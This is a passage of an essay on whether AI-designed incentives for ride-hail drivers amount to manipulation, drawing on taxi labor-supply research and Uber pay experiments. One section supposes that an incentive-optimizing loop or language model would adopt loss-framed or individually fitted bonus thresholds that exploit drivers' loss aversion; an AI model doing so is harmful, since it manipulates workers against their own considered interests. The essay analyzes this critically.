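# When AI-designed incentives for human behavior become manipulation

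## Incentives, targets and the question of manipulation

An incentive design is a scheme for influencing what people do. It includes the payment rule, who gets the offer, and how the offer is presented. Managers and marketers used to write these schemes by hand. Software now writes many of them, and it can learn from the behavior of thousands of people which combination of rule, recipient and wording produces the most work or sales. Some of what it learns is ordinary economics, such as that people drive more when driving pays more. But people also weigh losses more heavily than gains and dislike leaving a goal unfinished, and an incentive that relies on those tendencies is open to the charge of manipulation.

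Suppose a ride-hail driver has earned $190 in an evening and is tired and about to log off when the company messages her that she is $10 short of $200. The message is true, but it has no bearing on what the next trip pays, how long it will take or how far from home it will leave her. She has no special reason to reach $200. Still, she may well take another trip, and a company that has sent the same message to enough drivers knows roughly how many of them will. One could say that the company has informed her about her own earnings, or that it has manipulated her.

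### Four designs

Suppose a company wants more evening trips and offers a driver one of the following four simple incentives for the coming week.

- **Design A** pays $3 extra for each evening trip. This is a proportional bonus: there is no threshold.
- **Design B** pays $60 for 20 evening trips and shows a progress bar that fills as she drives. This is a threshold bonus.
- **Design C** credits the $60 to her account in advance and takes it back if she falls short of 20 trips. This is loss-framed pay.
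- **Design D** is B with the threshold set by a model, separately for each driver, just beyond the point where that driver usually stops.

| Evening trips | Bonus under A | Bonus under B | Bonus she keeps under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | $57 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| 21 | $63 | $60 | $60 |

At 20 trips, A and B cost the company the same. At 19, the driver has earned $57 under A and nothing under B, so the twentieth trip adds $3 under A and $60 under B. C has the same payment rule as B and differs only in description and timing. D may look identical to B on the screen. If the driver usually stops after 18 trips, the model may set her target at 20, and she sees the same sum, target and bar as under B. A colleague who usually stops after 27 may see a target of 30. Neither can tell from her own phone that a model fitted the target to her.

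A and B differ mainly in the payment rule, though B also adds the bar. B and C differ in presentation, and B and D differ in who gets which threshold. Anyone who finds D objectionable and B harmless must be objecting to the targeting, since nothing else has changed.

Designs close to A and B are in everyday use. Uber's *Driver Promotions* describes Boost+, which pays extra for trips that begin in a marked area during a set period, and Quest, which pays a sum for completing a number of trips, such as $100 for 30 trips over three days or $40 for 40 trips in a week. The second offer averages a dollar a trip, but a driver who stops at 39 gets none of it. *Quest Goals* (Giles, 2024), a company post, announced that drivers would complete a Quest by reaching an earnings total instead of a trip count. Drivers choose a tier before the period starts and can then follow their progress in the app. A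 banner above the tiers shows what they earned toward such goals the week before. Giles writes that the new goals "keep your earnings top of mind." This makes Quest fairly close to the message about $200, except that Uber does pay drivers something for reaching the goal.

### Reference points and near goals

Why would anyone drive for the sake of a round number? The usual explanation starts from the reference point, the level against which a person feels an outcome as a gain or a loss. Loss aversion is the habit of weighing a shortfall below that level more heavily than an equal gain above it. Write x for what the driver earns, r for her reference point and λ (lambda) for the extra weight on shortfalls. The value she feels is then:

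- x − r, if x is at or above r;
- λ(x − r), if x is below r.

When λ is 1, gains and losses count equally, so another dollar is worth the same on either side of the reference point r. When λ is above 1, the value function has a kink at r, and another dollar is worth less above r than below it. Suppose λ is 2 and r is $200. Ending the day at $190 registers as −20, and ending it at $210 registers as +10. Going from $190 to $200 is therefore worth 20, while the next $10 is worth only 10. As a result, a trip can seem worth taking just below r but not just above it. An income target is a reference point for earnings, usually daily, after which a worker is more likely to stop.

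If r can take any value, the formula can explain almost anything, so it matters where r comes from. Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers’ Labor Supply Revisited*, based it on expectations. Their driver has one target for income and another for hours, both equal to what she has learned to expect on that kind of day. Crawford and Meng estimated these targets from each driver's past averages for the same day of the week. The driver's total value combines the ordinary value of money and free time with the gain-loss term in a weighted average. If the gain-loss term has no weight, she behaves like the worker in economics textbooks, who normally works longer when hourly pay is higher. In this model, she may reach her income target early and go home after an unexpectedly good morning, whereas an expected rise in earnings also raises her target. Economists have argued since the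 1990s over whether taxi drivers actually behave this way.

Crawford and Meng's driver gets her target from experience. The message about $200 and design C are both attempts to set it from outside. Under B she presumably counts from her ordinary pay, so finishing is a gain of 60 and falling short is zero. Under C she may come to regard the credited $60 as hers, in which case finishing is zero and falling short is a loss of 60 times λ. If λ is 2, that loss is 120, and the same $60 gives her twice the incentive to finish. But if she treats the credit as a loan until the twentieth trip, her reference point doesn't change, and C differs from B only in its bookkeeping.

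The progress bar relies on a different effect, the goal gradient, which is the tendency to work harder or faster as a goal comes nearer. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed it in 1932, then timed rats on a straight runway and found that they ran faster as they approached the food. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) applied the idea to customers collecting stamps and points, and suggested that people respond to the proportion of the distance that remains. If a goal takes N steps and a person has done n, that proportion is (N − n)/N. In design B, the driver has 75 percent of the distance left after five trips and 10 percent left after 18. By this measure, she is closer to the goal with two of 20 trips left than she would be with two of five left, where 40 percent remains, although the remaining work is the same. A progress bar shows this fraction, and its designer chooses where it starts.

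Money explains part of B's effect. A cool-headed driver who has completed 19 trips would also take a 20th, because it pays the fare plus $60. At that point the money, the kink and the gradient all favor another trip, so a record showing that she kept driving isn't enough to separate their effects. The psychological effect is easier to isolate with the message about $200, because drivers get no bonus for reaching that amount.

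### How a system arrives at a design

A company can end up using this psychology even if nobody there has read about it. A system that designs incentives needs an objective, a set of options, data on how people responded to earlier offers, and a procedure for selecting the option that best meets the objective.

*Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a large-scale automated system for dividing the money for driver bonuses and rider promotions. Staff used to do this in spreadsheets, going by experience and past allocations. The system takes a business objective, a total budget, and a minimum and maximum for each type of incentive in each city. A neural network trained on experiments and data from past weeks predicts how a given split of the money would affect supply and demand, and an optimizer searches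 for the best split. In the reported deployment, the system ran every week.

That system decides how much to spend and where. In *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese delivery platform Meituan, study where to place the threshold itself. They combine three patterns of tiers, six requirements for days worked and six reward levels into 108 possible plans. Choosing one plan for each of five groups of riders gives about 15 billion combinations. The goal is to increase the number of deliveries riders complete beyond what they would have completed without the plan, while staying within a budget. Wu and colleagues reason that a tier riders would reach anyway produces no extra work, and that riders ignore a tier far out of reach. They conclude that "a well-placed tier sits just above the rider's usual volume."

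This is close to design D, though Wu and colleagues set tiers for groups with similar activity rather than for individuals, and they stress that riders choose the extra effort freely and that the reward is clearly stated. They used records of 3,000 real riders to test how well the method predicts costs and how fast it runs, but they simulated the riders who responded to offers, so their evidence doesn't show how real riders would respond, which is what matters here.

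Language models have begun to do parts of this work, so far mostly on customers. An AI model that proposes, targets or adjusts an incentive design can be called a designing model. *LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) describes one that targets discounts at the food-delivery company iFood. It reads a summary of a customer's past behavior, along with details such as the day and the meal, and estimates the smallest discount at which that customer would order. In a month-long trial on lapsed customers across Brazil, it raised the share who ordered by 1 percent and cut promotion costs by 6 percent compared with the company's earlier method. iFood then extended it to all lapsed customers. The gains were modest, but the targeting became much finer, with more than 1,000 clusters of customers instead of about 50 segments.

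*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for product recommendations at the video company Kuaishou. The agent looks up past experiments, writes a new strategy, tests it on live users, compares the result with earlier versions and writes the next one, storing failures as well as successes. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) proposes a similar process for writing notifications. A language model drafts four to eight versions of a notification, another model scores them, a further component picks the time to send, and users' reactions feed back into the system.

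Suppose that such a loop has A, B and C among its options, and that C brings in a few percent more trips for the same money. The loop selects C, even though no engineer has decided to exploit loss aversion and the code never mentions it. In the objective that Wu and colleagues use, a delivery counts the same whether the rider thought the money worth the hour or could not bear to leave a bar nearly full. A company can add restraints. Jiang and colleagues subtract a penalty when a protected measure gets worse, and the notification pipeline has a filter for unsupported claims. But a penalty covers only the harms somebody chose to measure, and the message about $200 would pass any fact check.

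### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

In everyday speech, persuading someone means giving her reasons that bear on her choice and letting her weigh them. The company persuades the driver if it tells her that demand near the airport is high tonight. Coercing her means making refusal so bad for her, typically by a threat, that she has no acceptable alternative. The company coerces her if it threatens to close her account should she log off. Manipulating her means getting her to act by influencing how she decides in some way other than offering good reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals."

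These are only working definitions, and the meaning of "manipulation" is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) roughly groups the rival definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and adds that some philosophers doubt it has a definition at all.

Pay is hard to classify in this scheme. Like a threat, a bonus changes what the driver's options are worth, but it makes one of them better. Design A seems innocent for that reason. It offers her $3 to take another trip, and she can see the whole incentive. The doubts about the other designs concern the bar, the advance credit and the fitted threshold rather than the money itself.

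A company might answer that it has to present a bonus somehow. It must pay either before the work or after, and it must set any threshold at some number. People have defended surgeons on similar grounds, since a surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and neither description is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The reply seems right that the inevitability of some influence is not a blanket excuse, but it leaves open whether a particular choice of threshold resembles the push.

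Whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong are therefore separate questions. Someone who counts as manipulation every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion is ever permissible. That would make it wrong to dress up for a job interview. The two questions can also have different answers in the driver's case. If the company used a nearly full bar to get an exhausted driver to go home and sleep, that may be manipulation, but many people would forgive it. Design A manipulates nobody if the company states it plainly, but offering it during a dangerous storm could still be wrong.

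## Taxi records and the dispute over income targets

The message about $200 can only work on a driver who cares how her earnings compare with some figure for the day. Economists have looked for such people mainly among New York's yellow cab drivers. A typical driver leases a cab for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, pays for the fuel and keeps all the fares. Unlike most employees, she can stop work whenever she likes, and her trip records show when she did.

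The dispute is over the wage elasticity of hours, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by one percent. In standard ("neoclassical") economics, it should be positive for a rise that lasts only a day, because one good day increases the reward for another hour of driving but hardly changes a driver's lifetime earnings. A driver with an income target reaches it sooner on a good day and goes home, so her elasticity is negative.

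### Shorter shifts on better days

Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler started the dispute with *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997). They used trip sheets, the paper forms on which drivers recorded the time and fare of each trip. One sample had 70 shifts by 13 drivers from the spring of 1994, another had 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers from eight days in 1990, and the third had 712 shifts by 712 drivers from three days in 1988. Camerer and colleagues divided each shift's fares by its hours to get average hourly earnings, and found that shifts were shorter when hourly earnings were higher. Farber (2014) recounts in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* that the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings was between −0.19 and −0.62, depending on the sample and the controls. This means that drivers worked 2 to 6 percent less on a day when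 hourly earnings were 10 percent higher.

Camerer and colleagues proposed that drivers set a daily income target and, because they are loss-averse, tend to stop working at about that point. A driver who followed this rule exactly would work hours equal to the target divided by the hourly wage, so the wage elasticity of her hours would be −1. With a target of $240, she would work 12 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays $30.

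Stopping at a target costs her money. Over the two days she works 20 hours for $480. Working ten hours each day would have earned her $500, and working the 12-hour shift on the better day would have earned her $520. Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers might learn this, and that experienced drivers would have more positive elasticities than new ones. Income targeting also seemed to explain why cabs are hard to find in the rain. If rain makes cabs busier, drivers reach their targets early and go home just when more people want a ride.

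### Dividing by hours

The economist Henry Farber doubted the 1997 analysis because it compared hours with average hourly earnings, which are fares divided by those same hours. An error that overstates hours therefore understates hourly earnings, and vice versa.

Suppose a driver works two 10-hour days and takes $240 on each, or $24 an hour. Somebody misreads her handwriting and enters 8 hours for the first day and 12 for the second. Her recorded wage is then $30 an hour on the short day and $20 an hour on the long one. This driver has no income target, but her record is the same as that of the driver with the $240 target, with the same elasticity of −1. Economists call this problem division bias.

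Camerer and colleagues knew about division bias. They used an instrumental variable, replacing each driver's hourly earnings with a prediction based on what other drivers earned on the same date, because an error on a driver's own sheet can't change what the others earned. The elasticities were indistinguishable from zero in the smallest sample, but in the two larger samples they moved further from zero, to between −0.93 and −1.31. Division bias alone therefore doesn't explain the 1997 result.

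The repair has its own weaknesses. The two larger samples cover only 11 dates between them, which leaves very few good and bad days to compare. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, repeat another of Farber's objections, that something about a particular date may affect both earnings and hours. For example, if many drivers want to be home early on the eve of a holiday, the few who stay out will find passengers easily. Hours will be short and hourly earnings high on that date, even if no driver has an income target. Using other drivers' earnings on that date doesn't solve the problem, because the holiday affects their earnings too.

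### The decision to stop

Farber's alternative was to drop the daily wage and look at each trip. Hourly earnings go up and down during a shift, and a driver doesn't know in the morning what her average will turn out to be. What she does decide, every time a passenger gets out, is whether to carry on. Farber (2003), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, estimated how the chance of stopping depends on what has happened so far:

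chance of stopping = α × hours worked + β × income earned + other factors.

The other factors include the time of day, the weather, the location and each driver's general tendency to stop early or late. If drivers work to an income target, β should be positive, meaning that when two drivers have both been out for eight hours, the one who has earned more should be more likely to go home.

According to Parkins, in *Reference Dependence*, Farber had 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers. Hours worked were the main influence on when drivers stopped work, and income was at best weakly related to it. Income seemed to matter until Farber controlled for differences between drivers and other factors, after which its effect was no longer statistically significant. In the journal version, *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he attributed the disagreement with Camerer and colleagues to differences in method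 and to how they had conceived and measured the daily wage.

A statistically insignificant estimate from a small sample can be consistent with a substantial effect. Farber estimated that another $100 raises the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. Thakral and Tô convert this to a relative effect, in which 10 percent more income raises the chance of stopping by about 1.2 percent of its usual level. The data are compatible with anything from a 2 percent fall to a 4.4 percent rise. That range includes both zero and the 3 percent that Thakral and Tô later found with far more data, so Farber's trip sheets could not be used to distinguish between them.

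### Targets that would not stay put

Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, ran a more direct test, using a model in which each driver has an unobserved income target and estimating the targets from when drivers stopped. As Crawford and Meng report, the model fitted better than a standard one, and the chance of stopping rose substantially when a driver reached the estimated target. Both results seemed to support Camerer and colleagues, but a given driver's target varied widely from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Farber concluded that targets could not play an important role. A target that might be $180 on Monday and $290 on Tuesday, with nothing in the model to explain the change, is of little use for predicting when a driver will stop.

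Crawford and Meng reanalyzed Farber's data using a different account of where targets come from. Farber's model gave each driver the same average target on every day of the week and treated any other variation in the target as random. Yet the drivers in his sample earned systematically more from Thursday to Sunday, and presumably knew it. Some of the apparent instability in their targets may have come from drivers expecting to earn more on a Saturday, for example. Crawford and Meng used separate targets for income and hours, and let both vary by day of the week.

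They then split the shifts according to whether the driver's early earnings were above or below what she could have expected. In the standard model this should make no difference, because a lucky morning earns her only a little more money and gives her no reason to leave sooner if it doesn't change what the afternoon will pay. But Crawford and Meng found that after a good start, the chance of stopping depended strongly on hours and hardly on income, and after a poor start it was the other way around.

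A target for income and another for hours can together explain this. After a good start, a driver reaches her income target first, and after a poor start, she reaches her hours target first. In both cases, the target she reached second had the stronger influence on when she stopped. So after a lucky morning, she may well work until her usual time even if she has already made her usual money. Income matters most after a bad morning, when she keeps driving to make up the shortfall.

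This also suggested how both Farber and Camerer and his colleagues could be partly right. Drivers work fewer hours when hourly earnings are higher if the income target determines when they stop that day, but earnings hardly affect their hours if the hours target does.

The result is less decisive than it looks. In the 2008 version of their paper, Crawford and Meng found the opposite pattern, with the first target mattering more. They attributed this to how they had divided the shifts, and changed the division. They count either pattern as evidence for targets, since both are inconsistent with the standard model if all drivers have the same preferences. That argument is fair, but a prediction that either pattern would confirm is not very risky. All of this evidence also came from only a few hundred trip sheets.

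### Five years of every trip

By 2008 New York's taxis carried electronic meters that recorded each fare, and the city's regulator collected the data. Farber obtained every trip from 2009 to 2013, about 180 million a year. He worked mainly with a random sample of 8,802 drivers, who drove just over five million shifts.

Farber first measured how much of the variation in earnings could have surprised drivers. If reference points follow expectations, only surprises can set off target behavior. He attributed 77 percent of the variation in average hourly earnings across the city to predictable differences between hours, days and seasons, 11 percent to permanent changes such as a fare increase, and 12 percent to everything else. By that estimate, targets could matter for at most about one-eighth of the variation. But the figure probably understates how often drivers are surprised, because it comes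 from citywide averages, in which one driver's lucky run to the airport and another's empty hour cancel out even though each surprised the driver.

Farber then repeated the 1997 analysis. The elasticity was about −0.1 when he used each driver's own hourly earnings, but about 0.59 (0.37 on day shifts and 0.63 on night shifts) when he instead used those of a separate group of drivers on the same date. The same correction had made the elasticity more negative in 1997.

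Farber also looked at the days when targets ought to be easiest to detect. A loss-averse driver stops at her target, with an elasticity of −1, only when hourly earnings are fairly close to what she expected. If they are far lower, she gets tired and stops before reaching the target, and slightly better pay would keep her out longer; if they are far higher, the money is good enough to keep her driving past it. Farber calculated that with λ at 1.5, which is low by the standards of laboratory studies, and an ordinary elasticity of 0.5, the range in which she stops at the target would run from about 14 percent below the expected wage to 13 percent above it. All but 39 of the 1,826 days fell within that range. Even on the half of days when earnings were closest to expectation, the elasticity was about 0.38.

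The records also did not support the idea that cabs are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their income targets early and go home. In rainy hours, cabs had passengers for about 5 percent more of the time, but traffic slowed and they covered about 2 percent fewer miles with passengers on board. Hourly earnings did not change, so rain did not bring drivers to their targets sooner. There were still about 7 percent fewer cabs on the street. Farber's explanation is that driving in the rain is unpleasant and pays nothing extra.

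Camerer and colleagues' suggestion about experience had more support. Among new drivers, the elasticity grew from about 0.3 in the second week to 0.6 after six months and 0.7 from the third year. Those who quit within their first 12 shifts had an elasticity close to zero. Drivers apparently learn to work longer when pay is higher, and the ones who respond least are more likely to leave. But even the newest drivers did not, on average, have negative elasticities.

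### The drivers who did not fit

Farber also estimated a separate elasticity for each driver with at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts, because an average can hide a minority who behave differently. In the 2014 version of his paper, about 25 percent of day-shift drivers and 11 percent of night-shift drivers had negative elasticities. Thakral and Tô report that the shares were one-third and one-seventh in the published 2015 version.

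Few of the one-third of day-shift drivers with negative estimated elasticities resemble Camerer and colleagues' target earner. An exact target earner would have an elasticity of −1, but in the 2014 version only about 2 percent of day-shift drivers had one below −0.25. The one-third share is also probably too high, because the individual estimates are noisy and some drivers whose true elasticity is slightly above zero will have negative estimates by chance.

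The gap between the shifts also has an ordinary explanation. A day-shift driver usually has to hand the cab over in the late afternoon, so she can adjust her hours mostly by changing when she starts, before she knows how good the day will be. A night-shift driver can see how the evening goes before deciding when to stop. Farber points out that if income targets were driving the results, night-shift drivers should have had the more negative elasticities because they are freer to choose their hours, but their elasticities were more positive.

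Still, when Farber applied his stopping model to the new data, income had a statistically significant effect on stopping during day shifts. By Thakral and Tô's calculation, his estimates imply that 10 percent more income raised the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours by about 9 percent on day shifts and by less than 1 percent on night shifts. The standard model does not obviously explain the day-shift effect.

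### A reference point that moves during the shift

Thakral and Tô suspected that both sides had been counting the wrong earnings. If a driver stops at a daily target of $260, it shouldn't matter whether a big fare came at ten in the morning or at three in the afternoon. They tested this with records of all the trips in 2013. After cleaning, the data covered 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers.

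Thakral and Tô had enough data to compare drivers who had been on shift for almost exactly the same time. Farber's equations had made stronger assumptions about how hours worked affect the decision to stop. Thakral and Tô tested those equations on simulated drivers who quit after a fixed number of hours, whatever they had earned. The equations could still produce a false but statistically significant effect of income, either positive or negative.

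Their main estimates concern a driver who finishes a trip after 8.5 hours, close to the median stopping time. The chance that she stops there is 13.2 percent. If she has earned 10 percent more than usual, about $26, the chance rises by 3 percent of itself, to roughly 13.6 percent. That is a small effect. The result changes when they separate the extra $26 by the hour in which she earned it:

| Hour of the shift in which she earned the extra $26 | Change in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours |
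|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% |
| 2 | +0.4% |
| 3 | −0.4% |
| 4 | +1.0% |
| 5 | +3.6% |
| 6 | +4.9% |
| 7 | +7.9% |
| 8 | +10.2% |

Money earned in the first four hours has no clear effect on a driver's chance of stopping, while money earned in the eighth hour raises it by about 10 percent, or 1.35 percentage points. Another ten minutes of work raises it by over 7 percent, so time worked still strongly affects the decision, as Farber had maintained. Neither a fixed daily target nor the standard model, in which drivers ignore what they have already earned, can explain the pattern in the table.

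Thakral and Tô explain it with an adaptive reference point. The driver begins with an expectation for the day, and after each trip her reference point moves part of the way toward her updated expectation:

new reference point = θ × old reference point + (1 − θ) × updated expectation.

If θ (theta) is 1, the reference point stays where it was in the morning, as in Camerer and colleagues' fixed target or Crawford and Meng's expected one. If θ is 0, the reference point adjusts fully to every surprise at once, so the driver is never ahead of or behind her expectations and behaves as the standard model predicts. Thakral and Tô estimate θ at 0.84 per trip, which means the reference point adjusts to about 40 percent of a surprise within an hour and about 90 percent within four.

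Suppose a driver expects to earn $260 and has, by luck, made $30 more than usual so far. If the extra money came an hour ago, her reference point has risen by about $12, so she is $18 closer to it than she would have been without the money and more likely to stop soon. If it came four hours ago, she has mostly got used to it. Her reference point has risen by $27, and she is only $3 closer. Thakral and Tô also estimate that a dollar is worth about 2.6 times as much to her below the reference point as above it. (This number combines λ with the weight she gives to gains and losses in general, because they cannot separate the two with these data.) With a fixed reference point, the estimate would be about 2, close to what Crawford and Meng had found.

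This does much to reconcile the two camps. Farber found weak effects of daily income because drivers have already adjusted to most of it by the time they think of stopping. The targets he estimated in 2008 seemed unstable because he looked for a single daily target, but the target changes during the day. His test on days with near-average earnings also assumed a fixed reference point, so it may well have missed a moving one. A moving reference point could also explain some null results elsewhere, such as a field experiment, mentioned by Thakral and Tô, that gave workers an unexpected sum of cash in the morning and found no effect on how much they worked. If people adjust within four hours, these workers would have adjusted to the cash before deciding when to stop.

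Thakral and Tô considered several other explanations. Drivers might earn more in an hour because they work harder, and then stop because they are tired. To test this, Thakral and Tô used the speed of nearby cabs to isolate earnings that came from light traffic. The effect of recent earnings remained, though the estimates became noisier. Inexperience did not explain the effect, since new drivers responded no more strongly than others. A shortage of cash did not explain it either, since drivers who owned their cabs, and therefore had wealth or could borrow, responded more strongly. This last finding is hard to reconcile with Farber's argument about night shifts, because the drivers with the most freedom looked most like target earners.

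### The same pattern without any targets

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025) challenge the reconciliation in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*. They argue that drivers who simply look ahead would produce the same patterns in the trip records. They use 27.8 million trips from the summer of 2012 and point to two features of the job.

Drivers take more breaks as a shift goes on, so a longer shift has lower average hourly earnings, even if the driver would have worked those hours anyway. When long shifts are compared with short ones, hours therefore appear to fall as the wage rises, which is what Camerer and colleagues saw.

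The other feature is geography, because the largest fares are often long trips from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx, where the next passenger is hard to find. A driver who has just finished such a trip has earned a lot in the past hour but can expect to earn little in the next. If she stops working then, it may be because of the empty drive back, but in the data she looks like someone who quit because she had recently made a lot of money.

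Buchholz and colleagues built these features into a model of a driver who weighs her expected earnings against the value of her time and has no reference point. Shifts simulated from the model showed both the negative elasticities and the stronger effect of recent earnings.

Thakral and Tô had anticipated part of this. When they controlled for the neighborhood where each trip ended, the estimated increase in the chance of stopping from extra money in the eighth hour fell from about 16 percent to 10 percent. They also found that good recent earnings generally predict better prospects, so a forward-looking driver ought to keep working. Buchholz and colleagues find the reverse after long trips. The two findings are compatible, since a busy hour in Manhattan probably means more business to come, while a single long fare to the Bronx does not. The two teams disagree about whether controls for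 neighborhood, time and weather can capture what a driver expects from the rest of her shift. Buchholz and colleagues think they can't, because the value of continuing depends on a chain of later decisions.

Their simulation shows that a model without reference points can explain the taxi data. This doesn't prove that drivers have none, and Petterson (2022), whom Buchholz and colleagues cite, estimated a forward-looking model of taxi drivers that includes reference dependence. Results for other flexible workers are mixed. Thakral and Tô list negative elasticities for taxi drivers in Singapore, pear packers in California and swordfish fishermen in Hawaii, and positive ones for taxi drivers in Stockholm and lobster fishermen in Florida. Experiments with Uber drivers have since found large positive elasticities.

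The most defensible reading is that drivers generally work more when driving pays more, and that very few follow a strict daily target. Some may be more inclined to stop after an unexpectedly good hour, but it is still unclear how much of that is psychological and how much comes from having to drive back from Queens without a passenger. If the $200 message works, it probably does so by giving most drivers a new target rather than reminding them of one they already had.

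### What a trip record leaves out

Even a perfect record of trips would leave part of the question unanswered. The taxi data show when a driver dropped off her last passenger, but not whether she then stopped work or spent forty minutes looking for another fare before giving up. They don't directly record breaks, and they omit cash tips, so a driver's own estimate of her earnings may differ from the recorded amount.

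More importantly, the records don't include a driver's reasons for stopping. A driver who goes home at $262 after a good last hour may have wanted $260, but she may also have been tired, promised to be home for dinner, or been close to home already. Crawford and Meng's hours target raises the same difficulty. As Thakral and Tô observe, a driver may have commitments at the time she expects to finish, which would look the same in the data as a target. Economists who estimate λ from such data are describing how drivers behave, and a driver could fit the description without ever having thought about a target.

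The records also can't show whether the driver was wrong to stop, because that depends on what she wants. Farber calls target behavior inefficient, and it is when measured in hours and dollars. But a driver might knowingly accept that inefficiency because she likes to know roughly what she will bring home each day, or because she fears she would otherwise quit early whenever she felt lazy.

A model that designs incentives from the same records has the same limitation. It can learn that a particular driver tends to leave after a good hour, and that an offer at that moment keeps her on the road. But her trip records don't show whether she was about to leave because of a passing mood or because she had sensibly decided to go home.

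## Ride-hail data on prices and bonuses

Like a taxi driver's, a ride-hail driver's hourly earnings depend on weather, traffic and luck, but they also depend on the company's decisions. The company can raise fares for ten minutes or offer a bonus to one driver and not another, and it records every offer. These records make it much easier to measure how pay affects the hours drivers work, but people often draw broader conclusions than the results support.

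Most of the good evidence concerns design A, which raises the price of every trip. People often treat evidence that drivers respond to A as evidence about design B, which pays drivers for reaching a threshold, or design D, which chooses a threshold for each driver.

### Higher fares and longer hours

Uber multiplies its normal fare when ride requests exceed the available drivers, a practice called surge pricing. In *Dynamic Pricing in a Labor Market* (2015), Keith Chen, then head of Uber's economic research, and Michael Sheldon studied about 25 million trips in five cities on UberX, the company's standard service. They estimated that drivers worked about 5 percent more when hourly earnings were 10 percent higher, an elasticity of about 0.5.

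Surge hours differ from other hours in more than the fare. Fares may surge early on New Year's Day because drivers would rather be at a party, and a simple comparison would then suggest that high fares keep drivers at home. Chen and Sheldon avoided this problem by using the rounding in Uber's multipliers. Suppose the software calculates a precise figure and rounds it to the nearest tenth, so that 1.249 becomes 1.2 and 1.251 becomes 1.3. Demand is nearly the same in both cases, but the second fare is about 8 percent higher, so any difference in driving should come from the fare. Chen and Sheldon concluded that surge pricing causes drivers to work longer.

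Sheldon (2016), in *Income Targeting and the Ridesharing Market*, repeated the 1997 taxi analysis with nine months of data from a ride-hail company in Chicago. The elasticity was positive and grew with experience. Even drivers who started with negative elasticities soon had positive ones, though some of that change is probably chance, since drivers selected for unusually low first estimates tend to have higher second ones. Sheldon then added random errors to the company's accurate records, and small errors were enough to make the elasticity negative. This demonstrates division bias directly, although it can't show how many errors the taxi drivers' trip sheets contained. The company did not let Sheldon name it or publish standard errors, so readers can't judge how precise his estimates are.

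Experiments that randomly assign pay provide even better evidence. *Uber vs. Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,600 Uber drivers in Boston who usually drove between 5 and 25 hours a week. Hall worked for Uber. The company normally kept 20 or 25 percent of a driver's fares, but the experiment offered drivers a week in which it kept nothing, which raised their pay per fare by 25 or 33 percent. A randomly chosen half got the offer first, and the other half served as a comparison group before getting the same offer.

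Drivers had to accept the offer, and those who accepted may have been planning a busy week anyway. Angrist and colleagues therefore compared everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not, and attributed the difference to the drivers who accepted. These drivers worked about 35 percent more hours, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. They do not seem to have worked less in neighboring weeks to compensate. Some may have driven less for Lyft, but drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft responded about as strongly as the rest.

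The Boston elasticity is more than twice the one that Chen and Sheldon found. One likely reason is that drivers knew about the free week in advance and could plan for it, whereas a surge may end before a driver at home reaches her car.

Angrist and colleagues see their results as evidence against income targeting, because weekly hours rose throughout the distribution. This is strong evidence against a weekly target but weaker evidence against a daily one. Sheldon mentions an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette in which bicycle messengers on higher pay worked less per day but on more days, so they worked more in total. The Boston drivers also worked on more days. A driver who stops at $200 every day but drives five days instead of three when pay rises would have a positive weekly elasticity, and a message about her daily earnings might still influence her.

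### Leases that drivers turned down

The 1,031 drivers who accepted the free week later received a harder choice. In two further weeks, Angrist and colleagues offered randomly chosen drivers a kind of lease, similar to what taxi drivers pay for their cabs. For a fixed sum of between $15 and $165, a driver could have Uber halve its commission for a week, drop it, or in some cases add 12.5 percent to her fares. The lease paid off if she took enough in fares:

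break-even fares = price of the lease ÷ reduction in the commission rate.

A driver who normally paid a 25 percent commission could pay $35 to halve it. She came out ahead once her fares passed $280, because 35 ÷ 0.125 = 280. The offer included this figure and a link to a calculator.

Angrist and colleagues set the prices so that about 60 percent of drivers would find a lease attractive, but only about 45 percent bought one. On average, drivers behaved as though a lease cost 1.5 times its actual price. A driver offered the $35 lease would therefore typically buy it only if she expected roughly $420 or more in fares. If she expected $400, she would typically decline the lease, even though paying $35 would save her $50.

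Ordinary dislike of risk would have to be implausibly strong to explain this, because the sums are small. Loss aversion explains it more easily. If the driver's reference point is what she would earn on the usual commission, a slow week with a lease leaves her with a loss, and a λ of about 2.5 is consistent with how often drivers refused. Inattention could also explain some refusals, since more than a third of the original 1,600 drivers did not accept even the free week, which could not have cost them anything. But only drivers who had accepted the free week were offered leases, which makes inattention a less likely explanation for refusing them. Unfamiliarity is not a good explanation either, because drivers who received a second lease offer were about as reluctant as before.

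In the Boston experiment, the same group of drivers worked much longer for higher pay and also passed up good bets, perhaps because they might lose a few dollars. If loss aversion is the right explanation, drivers who work more when pay rises may still be susceptible to the psychology of targets, although people sometimes take a positive elasticity as evidence that they aren't. A company might influence such drivers through what it presents as a loss.

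### From a higher price to a threshold

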